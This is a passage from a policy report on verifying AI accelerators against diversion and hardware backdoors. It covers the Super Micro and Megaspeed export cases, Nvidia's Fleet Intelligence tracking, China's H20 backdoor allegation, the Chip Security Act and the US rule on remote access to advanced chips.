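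None of these experiments gave a skilled opponent control of the building and a reason to cheat. The 2023 study came closest. Its red team and blue team did not share what they knew, but the red team picked its changes at random. The same format would suit a cluster of real accelerators. One team would control the machines for several months, with permission to swap cards, relay signals, hide jobs and open servers, while another tried to catch it using only the access that a treaty or statute would grant.

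## The field record: diverted chips, backdoor allegations and tracking in use

Unlike the laboratory tests, export cases involve an opponent who controls the building and has a reason to cheat. But they are messier evidence, because most of the detail comes from prosecutors and reporters, and the accused dispute much of it. The cases also cover the four unknowns unevenly. Nearly all are about where chips went and who held them. The best-known accusation about hidden functions came from a Chinese regulator, and none of the cases below depended on altered firmware.

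### The Super Micro case

On 17 March 2026, prosecutors in New York filed a sealed indictment against three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The court unsealed the indictment two days later. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company confirmed its connection to the three and noted that it was not a defendant.

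The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the allegations. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repackage them and send them on to China. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment refers to Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs. Exporting these to China required a licence, which neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had.

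Press reports often merge two amounts in the case. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they do not give a total for diversion over the whole period. The release gives no number of chips. An FBI official quoted in it mentions "hundreds of servers". At half a million dollars or more per server, that would fit the smaller amount much better than the larger one.

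Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged dummy servers for inspections by the manufacturer and the Commerce Department after the real ones had gone to China. An audit that only counts machines can miss such a substitution. A challenge to each GPU's device key would have been much harder to pass, because a non-working replica cannot sign anything. But inspectors would have had to power up the servers, and a storage warehouse may lack the electricity and cooling to do so. The release does not state whether the Commerce Department's inspectors were deceived.

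According to Nonpro Archive's reading of the indictment, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a friendly auditor. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro, the manufacturer in this case, to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. If the charges are true, a Super Micro director was organising the kind of diversion the company had been asked to look for. This is good evidence for using auditors from outside the sales chain.

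Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun admitted his own part, but his plea does not prove the dollar amounts or the guilt of the other two. Super Micro said in August that an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the alleged scheme.

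### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, is under criminal investigation, but American prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early December 2026. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. The dispute is about where the chips are now and who uses them; importing them is not evidence of a crime.

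dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* reports the official timeline, from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and Commerce agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead.

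The two departments confirmed this only in mid-November 2026, after press reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive drew attention to the company. Later that month the US government added Megaspeed and its affiliates to a trade blacklist. It cited a significant risk of diversion but presented no evidence that any had occurred, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police have been separately investigating possible breaches of domestic law since at least October 2025, when they confirmed the investigation to Cherney of Reuters.

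Press accounts differ on what Megaspeed allegedly did. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* repeats a claim from October 2025 that it helped move about $2 billion of chips into China by importing and then re-exporting them. Cherney, summarising a New York Times report from the same month, describes chips that went to Malaysia and Indonesia and appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely. A location check could in principle expose chips that had entered China, as in the first account, but chips used remotely from a permitted country would pass it every time.

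Megaspeed has Chinese customers. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, relaying Deutsche Welle, names Alibaba as the largest. This does not show whether any chips were also sent to China. The main public reason to suspect they were is that, according to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed imported more chips than its disclosed data centres had capacity for. But some of the chips could be in storage or at undisclosed sites.

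Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion. In late 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. According to the Bloomberg report, the company later acknowledged that it had identified "substantially" all of them. If, for example, Nvidia had found 98% of the $4.6 billion worth of hardware, about $92 million worth would be unaccounted for.

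Huang's testimony made Nvidia appear to know even less about Megaspeed. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries or what checks Nvidia had made. The committee's Republican majority chose those points for a press release, and Nvidia's records may contain much that Huang could not recall. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

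He also told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after it blocked some inspections. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* adds that Nvidia was not allowed to open certain boxes at one site. A supplier has no legal power to open a customer's boxes, so Nvidia could only stop selling. But Tom's Hardware relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the regulator had approved further deliveries to a company it was investigating. A mandatory audit would have given someone the right to look inside the boxes, though it would not have revealed who was renting the chips.

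### How much diversion there is

Nvidia was playing down smuggling as late as October 2026, when a spokesperson said that governments and the press had identified only "insignificant diversion" of its products. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The October claim covered only identified diversion, so it could be true even if the real total were large. Huang makes another narrow claim in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

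Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are rare and imprecise. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, puts the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The other available figures are narrower in scope.

| Amount | Period | What it measures | Status |
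|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 2024–2025 | Servers that Company-1 bought | Allegation in the Super Micro indictment |
| At least $510 million | Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers diverted to China through Company-1 | Allegation in the same indictment |
| $4.6 billion | 2022–2025 | Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware, diverted or not | Press reports, cited by C4ADS |
| $13.4 million | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments of GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | C4ADS' analysis of trade data |
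| $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions | C4ADS' analysis of Chinese government records |

Such amounts are small beside Nvidia's revenue, but the servers could matter a great deal to a buyer in China. The full $2.5 billion is about 1.2% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026, and part of it paid for components that Nvidia does not make. The universities in C4ADS' records paid about $30,000 per chip, and at that price $510 million would buy at most 17,000 chips, or fewer once the rest of each server is paid for. Yet 10,000 chips running for a month can reach the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so a purchase of that size could be enough to train a large model.

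The known cases cannot be scaled up to a total, because nobody knows what share of shipments investigators detect. C4ADS' 50 shipments would imply 100 if investigators detect half, and 5,000 if they detect one in a hundred. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. The Super Micro case supports this, since prosecutors allege that one group used unmarked boxes to move 38 times as much in a few weeks as C4ADS found in three years of trade data.

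The known cases are also not representative of the rest. Singapore began a fraud investigation into servers in early 2025 after an anonymous tip, Fortune reported. Megaspeed bought so much that its orders stood out. Fortune (2026) describes two smaller attempts that law enforcement disrupted, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. A smuggler who buys in modest quantities and has loyal staff is less likely to appear in these records.

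More prosecutions don't necessarily mean more smuggling. The joint statement on Megaspeed counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations under the Trump administration, but this number would also rise if the authorities looked harder. To measure the rate of diversion, someone would have to pick chips at random from the sales records and find out where each one is. Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department has published such a survey.

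### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs introduced in 2025, could make a survey of this kind much easier. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud providers (often called neoclouds) outside the United States to use the service. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says that the requirement covers only some of these providers, and that the tool will verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits.

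The service relies on an agent, a small program that customers install on their servers. When Nvidia presented the service in December 2025, it said that the agent read power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, temperatures, errors and software settings, and could not change how a GPU worked. The agent also checks the GPU's integrity by attestation. Reuters reported at the time that the location feature would estimate where a chip was by timing replies to Nvidia's servers. The feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, which has stronger attestation features than Hopper or the older Ampere, and Nvidia was still examining options for the two earlier generations.

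Support for older chips matters because two of the three GPUs in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200, are Hopper chips. Hopper GPUs can sign attestation reports, but it is unclear from Martin's and CBS News's accounts of Nvidia's announcement whether the new requirement covers location checks on them. Neither account gives a deadline, an error rate, the accuracy of the location check or a penalty for providers that refuse. It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department will receive the signed reports or only Nvidia's conclusions.

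Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, or somewhat more if many of the monitored GPUs are newer, faster chips. Nvidia has also marketed the tool as a way to monitor fleet health, so some customers may never have used it to prove where their chips are. Until the new requirement takes effect, the tool covers only GPUs whose owners chose to install the agent, and smugglers are unlikely to be among them.

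If the tool were compulsory, a provider would have to account for every chip that did not report. If it had bought 8,000 GPUs and only 7,200 reported from its data centre in Malaysia, the other 800 might be broken, in storage or in China, but an inspector would know how many to ask about and which serial numbers to look for. This would work only if the provider had a deadline for switching on new chips, since neither a server in a warehouse nor a smuggled one would report. Without a deadline, Company-1 could have explained missing reports by saying that its servers were in storage, where it supposedly kept them.

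The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not cloud providers, such as the Chinese universities in C4ADS' records and possibly Company-1. For neoclouds, the tool shows where a chip is but not who rents it. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access address rentals separately.

Honest providers seem willing to cooperate if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new rules would cast suspicion on a whole region.

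The largest weakness is that Nvidia runs the check on its own customers. It makes the chips, certifies their keys, operates the servers that time the replies and earns money from the companies it is checking. Nvidia has described the tool as an open-source project, which lets customers see what the agent sends but does not let a regulator verify the results on Nvidia's side. Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed, so it does not always put sales first, but its earlier assurances about that customer show why a regulator should not depend on the maker's word. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. The Commerce Department could depend less on Nvidia by operating its own timing servers and checking the signed reports itself, though it would still rely on Nvidia's root key.

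### The H20 backdoor allegation

Foreign owners may see the same tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and to supply supporting documents. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

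Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that they contained kill switches, and argued that building one in would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

The regulator published no suspicious code, network traffic or circuit images with its accusation, and no public technical test appears to have settled the matter since. The lawmakers' proposals show what some American politicians wanted future chips to do, but they are little evidence about the H20s already in use. Both sides also had commercial interests. Nvidia had just received assurances that it could resume selling the H20 in China, while Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips.

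The regulator has the lighter burden of proof, because a single demonstration of an H20 obeying an unauthorised command would prove its case. Chinese operators had large numbers of these chips in their own buildings, so government laboratories could extract the firmware and record everything the chips sent over the network. The lack of a published finding is therefore some evidence against a crude backdoor that regularly contacts its maker, but only weak evidence against one that waits for a secret trigger. A government that found a backdoor might also keep quiet and study it.

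Nvidia cannot prove its denial so easily, but it could let a laboratory acceptable to Beijing audit the firmware, including its source code. That would address much of the suspicion. It would leave the circuits unchecked, and published imaging methods are far too slow for routine checks of a chip this large.

Attestation would not help here, because Beijing suspects the firmware that Nvidia itself approved. Fleet Intelligence has the same problem, because an owner can read the agent's source code and block its connections but cannot inspect the closed firmware underneath in the same way.

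No one has publicly confirmed a backdoor in an AI chip, but the public record on backdoors is even less informative than the one on smuggling. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no trace outside the chip, unlike the diversion of a server, which can leave invoices, customs entries and witnesses.

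## The legal record: what governments require of chip makers and owners

None of the American, European or Chinese rules described here requires anyone to look for such a backdoor or to inspect an AI chip's circuitry, and none sets a common standard for attestation. Most of the new law is American and concerns where chips go and who uses them. Of the six checks in the audit designs (identity, inventory, location, circuitry, firmware and use), location is the closest to becoming compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require it, was close to passing Congress in early December 2026.

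### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill. Negotiators have worked on the wording since then, so the final version may differ in detail.

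The June text covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. The duty arises when somebody exports a covered product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. A GPU already installed in Malaysia would need nothing new until its owner sent it abroad or another user took it over. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC would not have to add anything to the chips they make for others, though the Commerce Department could ask them for records.

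Each covered product would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. That means a country under an American arms embargo, or any other country that the Commerce Secretary adds. The mechanism does not have to be part of the chip. The bill lists these alternatives:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination;
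- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- timed location checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination, that in Commerce's view can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

In the bill, "attestations" means the company statements, not the signed reports that chips produce. Signed reports could qualify under the last alternative, but the bill does not require them or set a format.

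Commerce may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. It might accept statements from a large American cloud company about its foreign data centres if the company kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A small provider in Southeast Asia might have to run location checks instead. On-site audits are therefore optional, and the bill does not require the auditor to be independent of the seller. Commerce could add that requirement in its regulations, and the friendly auditor alleged in the Super Micro case is a good reason to do so.

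If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have 210 days, until late July 2027, to study the options and send Congress its recommendations. It would have to propose regulations by late September and issue the final ones by the end of 2027. The committee's March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text would make it easier for Commerce to require little, because it limits the regulations to what is consistent with the department's own recommendations and to techniques feasible on the day the bill became law.

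By the end of 2028, and then every year for three years, Commerce would have to assess how well methods against tampering work, how much they cost, whether they slow the chip down and whether they create new weaknesses. It would also have to estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat them at scale, which would test Ansari's assumption that altering thousands of chips is too expensive even for a state. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment, so the first might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

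### How the bill changed

The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft marked up over the May bill, keeps much of the original wording. Most of the changes since then have loosened the duties.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any mechanism that can verify whether someone diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
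| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of diversion and tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Who must supply records if Commerce asks | Licence holders | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
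| Checks on what chips compute | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned |

Under the older reporting clause, a licence holder had to tell Commerce promptly after getting credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The 2026 text lets Commerce decide whether to require reports. If it does, the threshold for reporting could be much lower, because a company would have to report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. A smuggled server that never responded would then have to be reported, whereas under the older clause the exporter could wait until it had credible information.

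The wider power to demand records is also an improvement. The 2025 wording would have reached only companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. The bill would now let Commerce collect information from resellers and shippers and use it to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, much like the one Ansari describes. But the bill only permits such a register, so a future Commerce Secretary could decide not to keep one.

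The May 2025 bill would also have made Commerce study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. China's internet regulator feared something similar in the H20. The 2026 text drops the study and adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. This clause doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the bill leaves its other enforcement powers intact, so a suspicious buyer in Beijing has little reason to treat the clause as a guarantee.

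Commerce could also waive any of the requirements. It would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips the law does not cover. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The clause addresses a real problem, because a buyer who dislikes tracking may choose a Chinese accelerator that lacks it.

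### The dispute over feasibility and strength

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. But Nvidia apparently told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, in private that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America relayed in November 2026.

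A second-hand report of a private conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia's later conduct supports this one. Nvidia can hardly argue that tracking is infeasible while it requires some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence. The objection that tracking is untested is stronger, because nobody has published a trial in which a dishonest owner tried to defeat it. The bill partly addresses this objection by having Commerce study the mechanisms before it proposes regulations.

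The published cost estimate covers only part of the bill's burden on industry. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies without export licences to spend less than $214 million a year on supplying information. But it does not count new conditions on an export licence as a mandate, so the estimate leaves out much of what exporters would pay for the mechanisms themselves. The office also expects the bill to create work for ten more Commerce employees, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not mention inspecting data centres, so someone else would probably have to pay for on-site audits.

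Other critics think the bill asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits need only be "periodic", not random or at very short notice like nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is about inspection practice and is sound. An owner with two sites could show auditors the same servers at both if they came on different days and did not record serial numbers. Commerce could introduce random inspections without new legislation, since a random inspection programme can also be periodic.

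Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. The first seems reasonable for regulations that need public consultation. The later ones are harder to defend, because chips exported between now and 2030 might never receive the stronger mechanisms.

The bill's prospects improved greatly on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved it, according to Eastland's sources. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed before negotiators could attach it to the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that also says Scott backed the chip measures. Eastland's sources said the changes to the bills were minimal and expected the full package as soon as that week, but it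 was not yet public when she wrote.

Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. That record makes the package likely to pass, but individual measures proposed for it can still be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed before the final vote.

Scott also approved the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As Eastland describes them, neither would create an audit of the chips themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Huizenga's text would not guarantee that, because Commerce could accept a company's periodic statement instead of a tag.

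### Renting chips instead of buying them

Even a perfect location check misses a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, tries to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

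The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the figure from TechCrunch. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it has a TPP of about 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The threshold is therefore low enough to obstruct the training of very large models at any one provider, but it still allows a good deal of smaller work.

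A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one unit. That should cover a single company that splits a cluster across two buildings. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a developer who rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies and connects them with its own software, since the providers would not necessarily know about each other. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

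If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one if they want to continue. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. If a centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before shipping.

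These checks are on paperwork, so a shell company with a plausible owner in Singapore could pass them. One exemption depends on what the chips compute. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, needs no licence if someone files a notice with the bureau. The published summaries of the rule describe no technical test of whether a customer is running a recommender or training a language model. Attestation could in principle provide one, at least for programs that run inside a TEE.

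The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, these reports include the parties, the destination, the product name, the quantity and the date, but its list does not include serial numbers. Without them, an inspector could use the reports to check that a site has 4,000 GPUs, but not that they are the same ones the exporter shipped.

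The rule's legal basis may be vulnerable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. If a court agreed with the bureau's earlier view, the rule could lose much of its force until Congress acted. The AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions might then fill the gap.

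Countries that host data centres are beginning to set their own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies new procedures for checking what they export. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has approval or another exception applies. Under one exception, an approved factory or packager attests to characteristics of the finished chip, such as its approximate number of transistors. The November rule narrows these exceptions for designers in China and several other countries. These requirements make it harder to disguise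 an AI chip as something else, but a transistor count only measures the size of a circuit and can't show whether it has a hidden function.

| Check | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of each chip | No explicit duty; Commerce may demand records | Reports name the product, not the individual chip |
| Inventory | One of several alternatives | Monthly delivery reports for some buyers in five countries |
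| Location | Compulsory check for diversion, by a method Commerce chooses | Declared destination |
| Circuitry | None | Statements about some finished chips, without a search for Trojans |
| Firmware | None | None |
| Use | None | Licence above a threshold, based on customer records |

### Rules about the chip itself

American law has come closest to compulsory laboratory testing with a condition on exports to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's licensing policy of January 2026 then required independent testing in the United States before shipment. The laboratory had to confirm the chip's performance, because the policy applied only to chips below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. This protected the American government against exporters selling chips that were too powerful.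 The laboratory did not have to search the circuits for Trojans or review the firmware, so the test gave Chinese buyers no assurance about backdoors.

The condition had little practical effect at first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

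For its own purchases, the American government avoids suspect chips instead of inspecting them. Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or from others that the government links to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* (2026) traces the ban to concern in Congress that adversaries could insert hardware backdoors and malicious firmware during production. Under the proposed regulations, contractors would make a "reasonable inquiry" into their products, but the statute lets them rely on their suppliers' certifications and does not require independent audits. Such a ban is easy to apply, but it does not protect against a Trojan in a chip from an approved maker.

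The European Union regulates the security of the product more directly. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, a definition broad enough to include AI accelerators. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, when makers will have to assess security risks, protect products against unauthorised access, keep technical documentation and supply security updates. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A regulator with good reason can demand internal documents about a product's design and production, which is more access than the American rules described above give anyone.

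The act lets most makers assess their own products. Makers of processors with security functions can do so only if they follow recognised European standards, and tamper-resistant processors need an outside assessor. Whether a GPU with a root of trust belongs in either category is debatable, because its main job is computation. The EU's voluntary certification scheme for such products, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria. A maker could use it to have a laboratory test an accelerator's root of trust, but neither the act nor the scheme requires anyone to image a whole GPU or prescribes one attestation format for all makers.

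China relies on reviews that its regulators can open case by case. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since February 2022, operators of critical infrastructure must seek a review before buying network products that may affect national security. The list of such products includes high-performance computers and servers. Reviewers consider whether someone could illegally control or disrupt the equipment, and whether a foreign government could cut off the supply. They can demand documents from the operator, and the supplier has to cooperate. The measures do not require a technical examination of the circuits.

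A failed security review can shut a foreign chipmaker out of part of a country's market. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed its review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It cited serious security problems but published no technical details, so Micron's other customers could not tell whether their own chips were affected.

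## Expert judgement: does the absence of both remedies leave everyone uncertain?

The main studies support only parts of the claim that the lack of compulsory audits and of a common standard for confidential computing leaves everyone uncertain. Several experts and companies have come close to making the full claim, and the Micron and H20 cases make it seem plausible.

### Who makes the claim

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, comes nearest. It compares AI with the used-car market before the odometer. Sellers knew how worn a car was but buyers did not, so buyers feared the worst and were reluctant to buy. The odometer let sellers prove how far a car had travelled, and the market thrived. Similarly, AI developers today cannot prove how they trained a model, or what safeguards it has, without giving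 someone full access to it. To solve this, IFP wants tamper-proof security hardware on AI chips, and proposes a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. It also wants independent experts to be able to check the design for backdoors, but does not call for compulsory audits.

The day after Nvidia denied that its H20 chips had backdoors, an opinion piece in the People's Daily asked the company for "convincing proof of security", as Jiang (2025) reported. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, quoted by Chinascope, said that the denial lacked technical evidence, and mentioned technical audits, code reviews or third-party verification as ways to build trust. A journalist at Windows Central wrote that a company hiding backdoors would issue the same denial. Even Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which rejects built-in controls, says that product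 security requires independent validation and compliance with global standards. But none of these sources said that only an audit and a confidential-computing standard together would be enough.

As an argument, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Makers and owners keep important facts about AI chips secret.
2. An honest company and a dishonest one would make the same reassuring statement about those facts.
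3. Outsiders have no other evidence.
4. Outsiders therefore have to guess, and cautious ones will assume the worst.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which usually goes unstated. IFP's comparison with used cars casts doubt on that premise, since buyers of used cars also rely on mechanics, service records and warranties. "Everyone" is also too broad, because Nvidia knows its own design and operators know where their chips are. The second premise holds only if lying carries no penalty. If operators must sign a statement and risk prosecution for a false one, some dishonest operators will refuse, so a signature is some evidence of honesty, though weak.

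Some evidence suggests that governments do assume the worst. Baker and colleagues note that American controls on high-end AI chips cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. They suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could replace bans on whole countries. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) likewise warns that export controls must be far-reaching to work, which harms American firms.

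### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator is diverting chips. Nobody has measured the real rate. The operator reports that every chip is where it should be. An operator that was diverting chips would report the same, so the regulator's estimate stays at 10%.

Now suppose an independent audit would catch a diverter 95% of the time and never accuse an honest operator. Of 1,000 such operators, 100 divert chips and 900 do not. The audit clears all 900 honest operators and 5 of the diverters, so the chance that a cleared operator is diverting chips is 5/905, or about 0.6%. In general, if p is the regulator's initial estimate and d is the audit's chance of catching a diverter, the chance after a clean audit is

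p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

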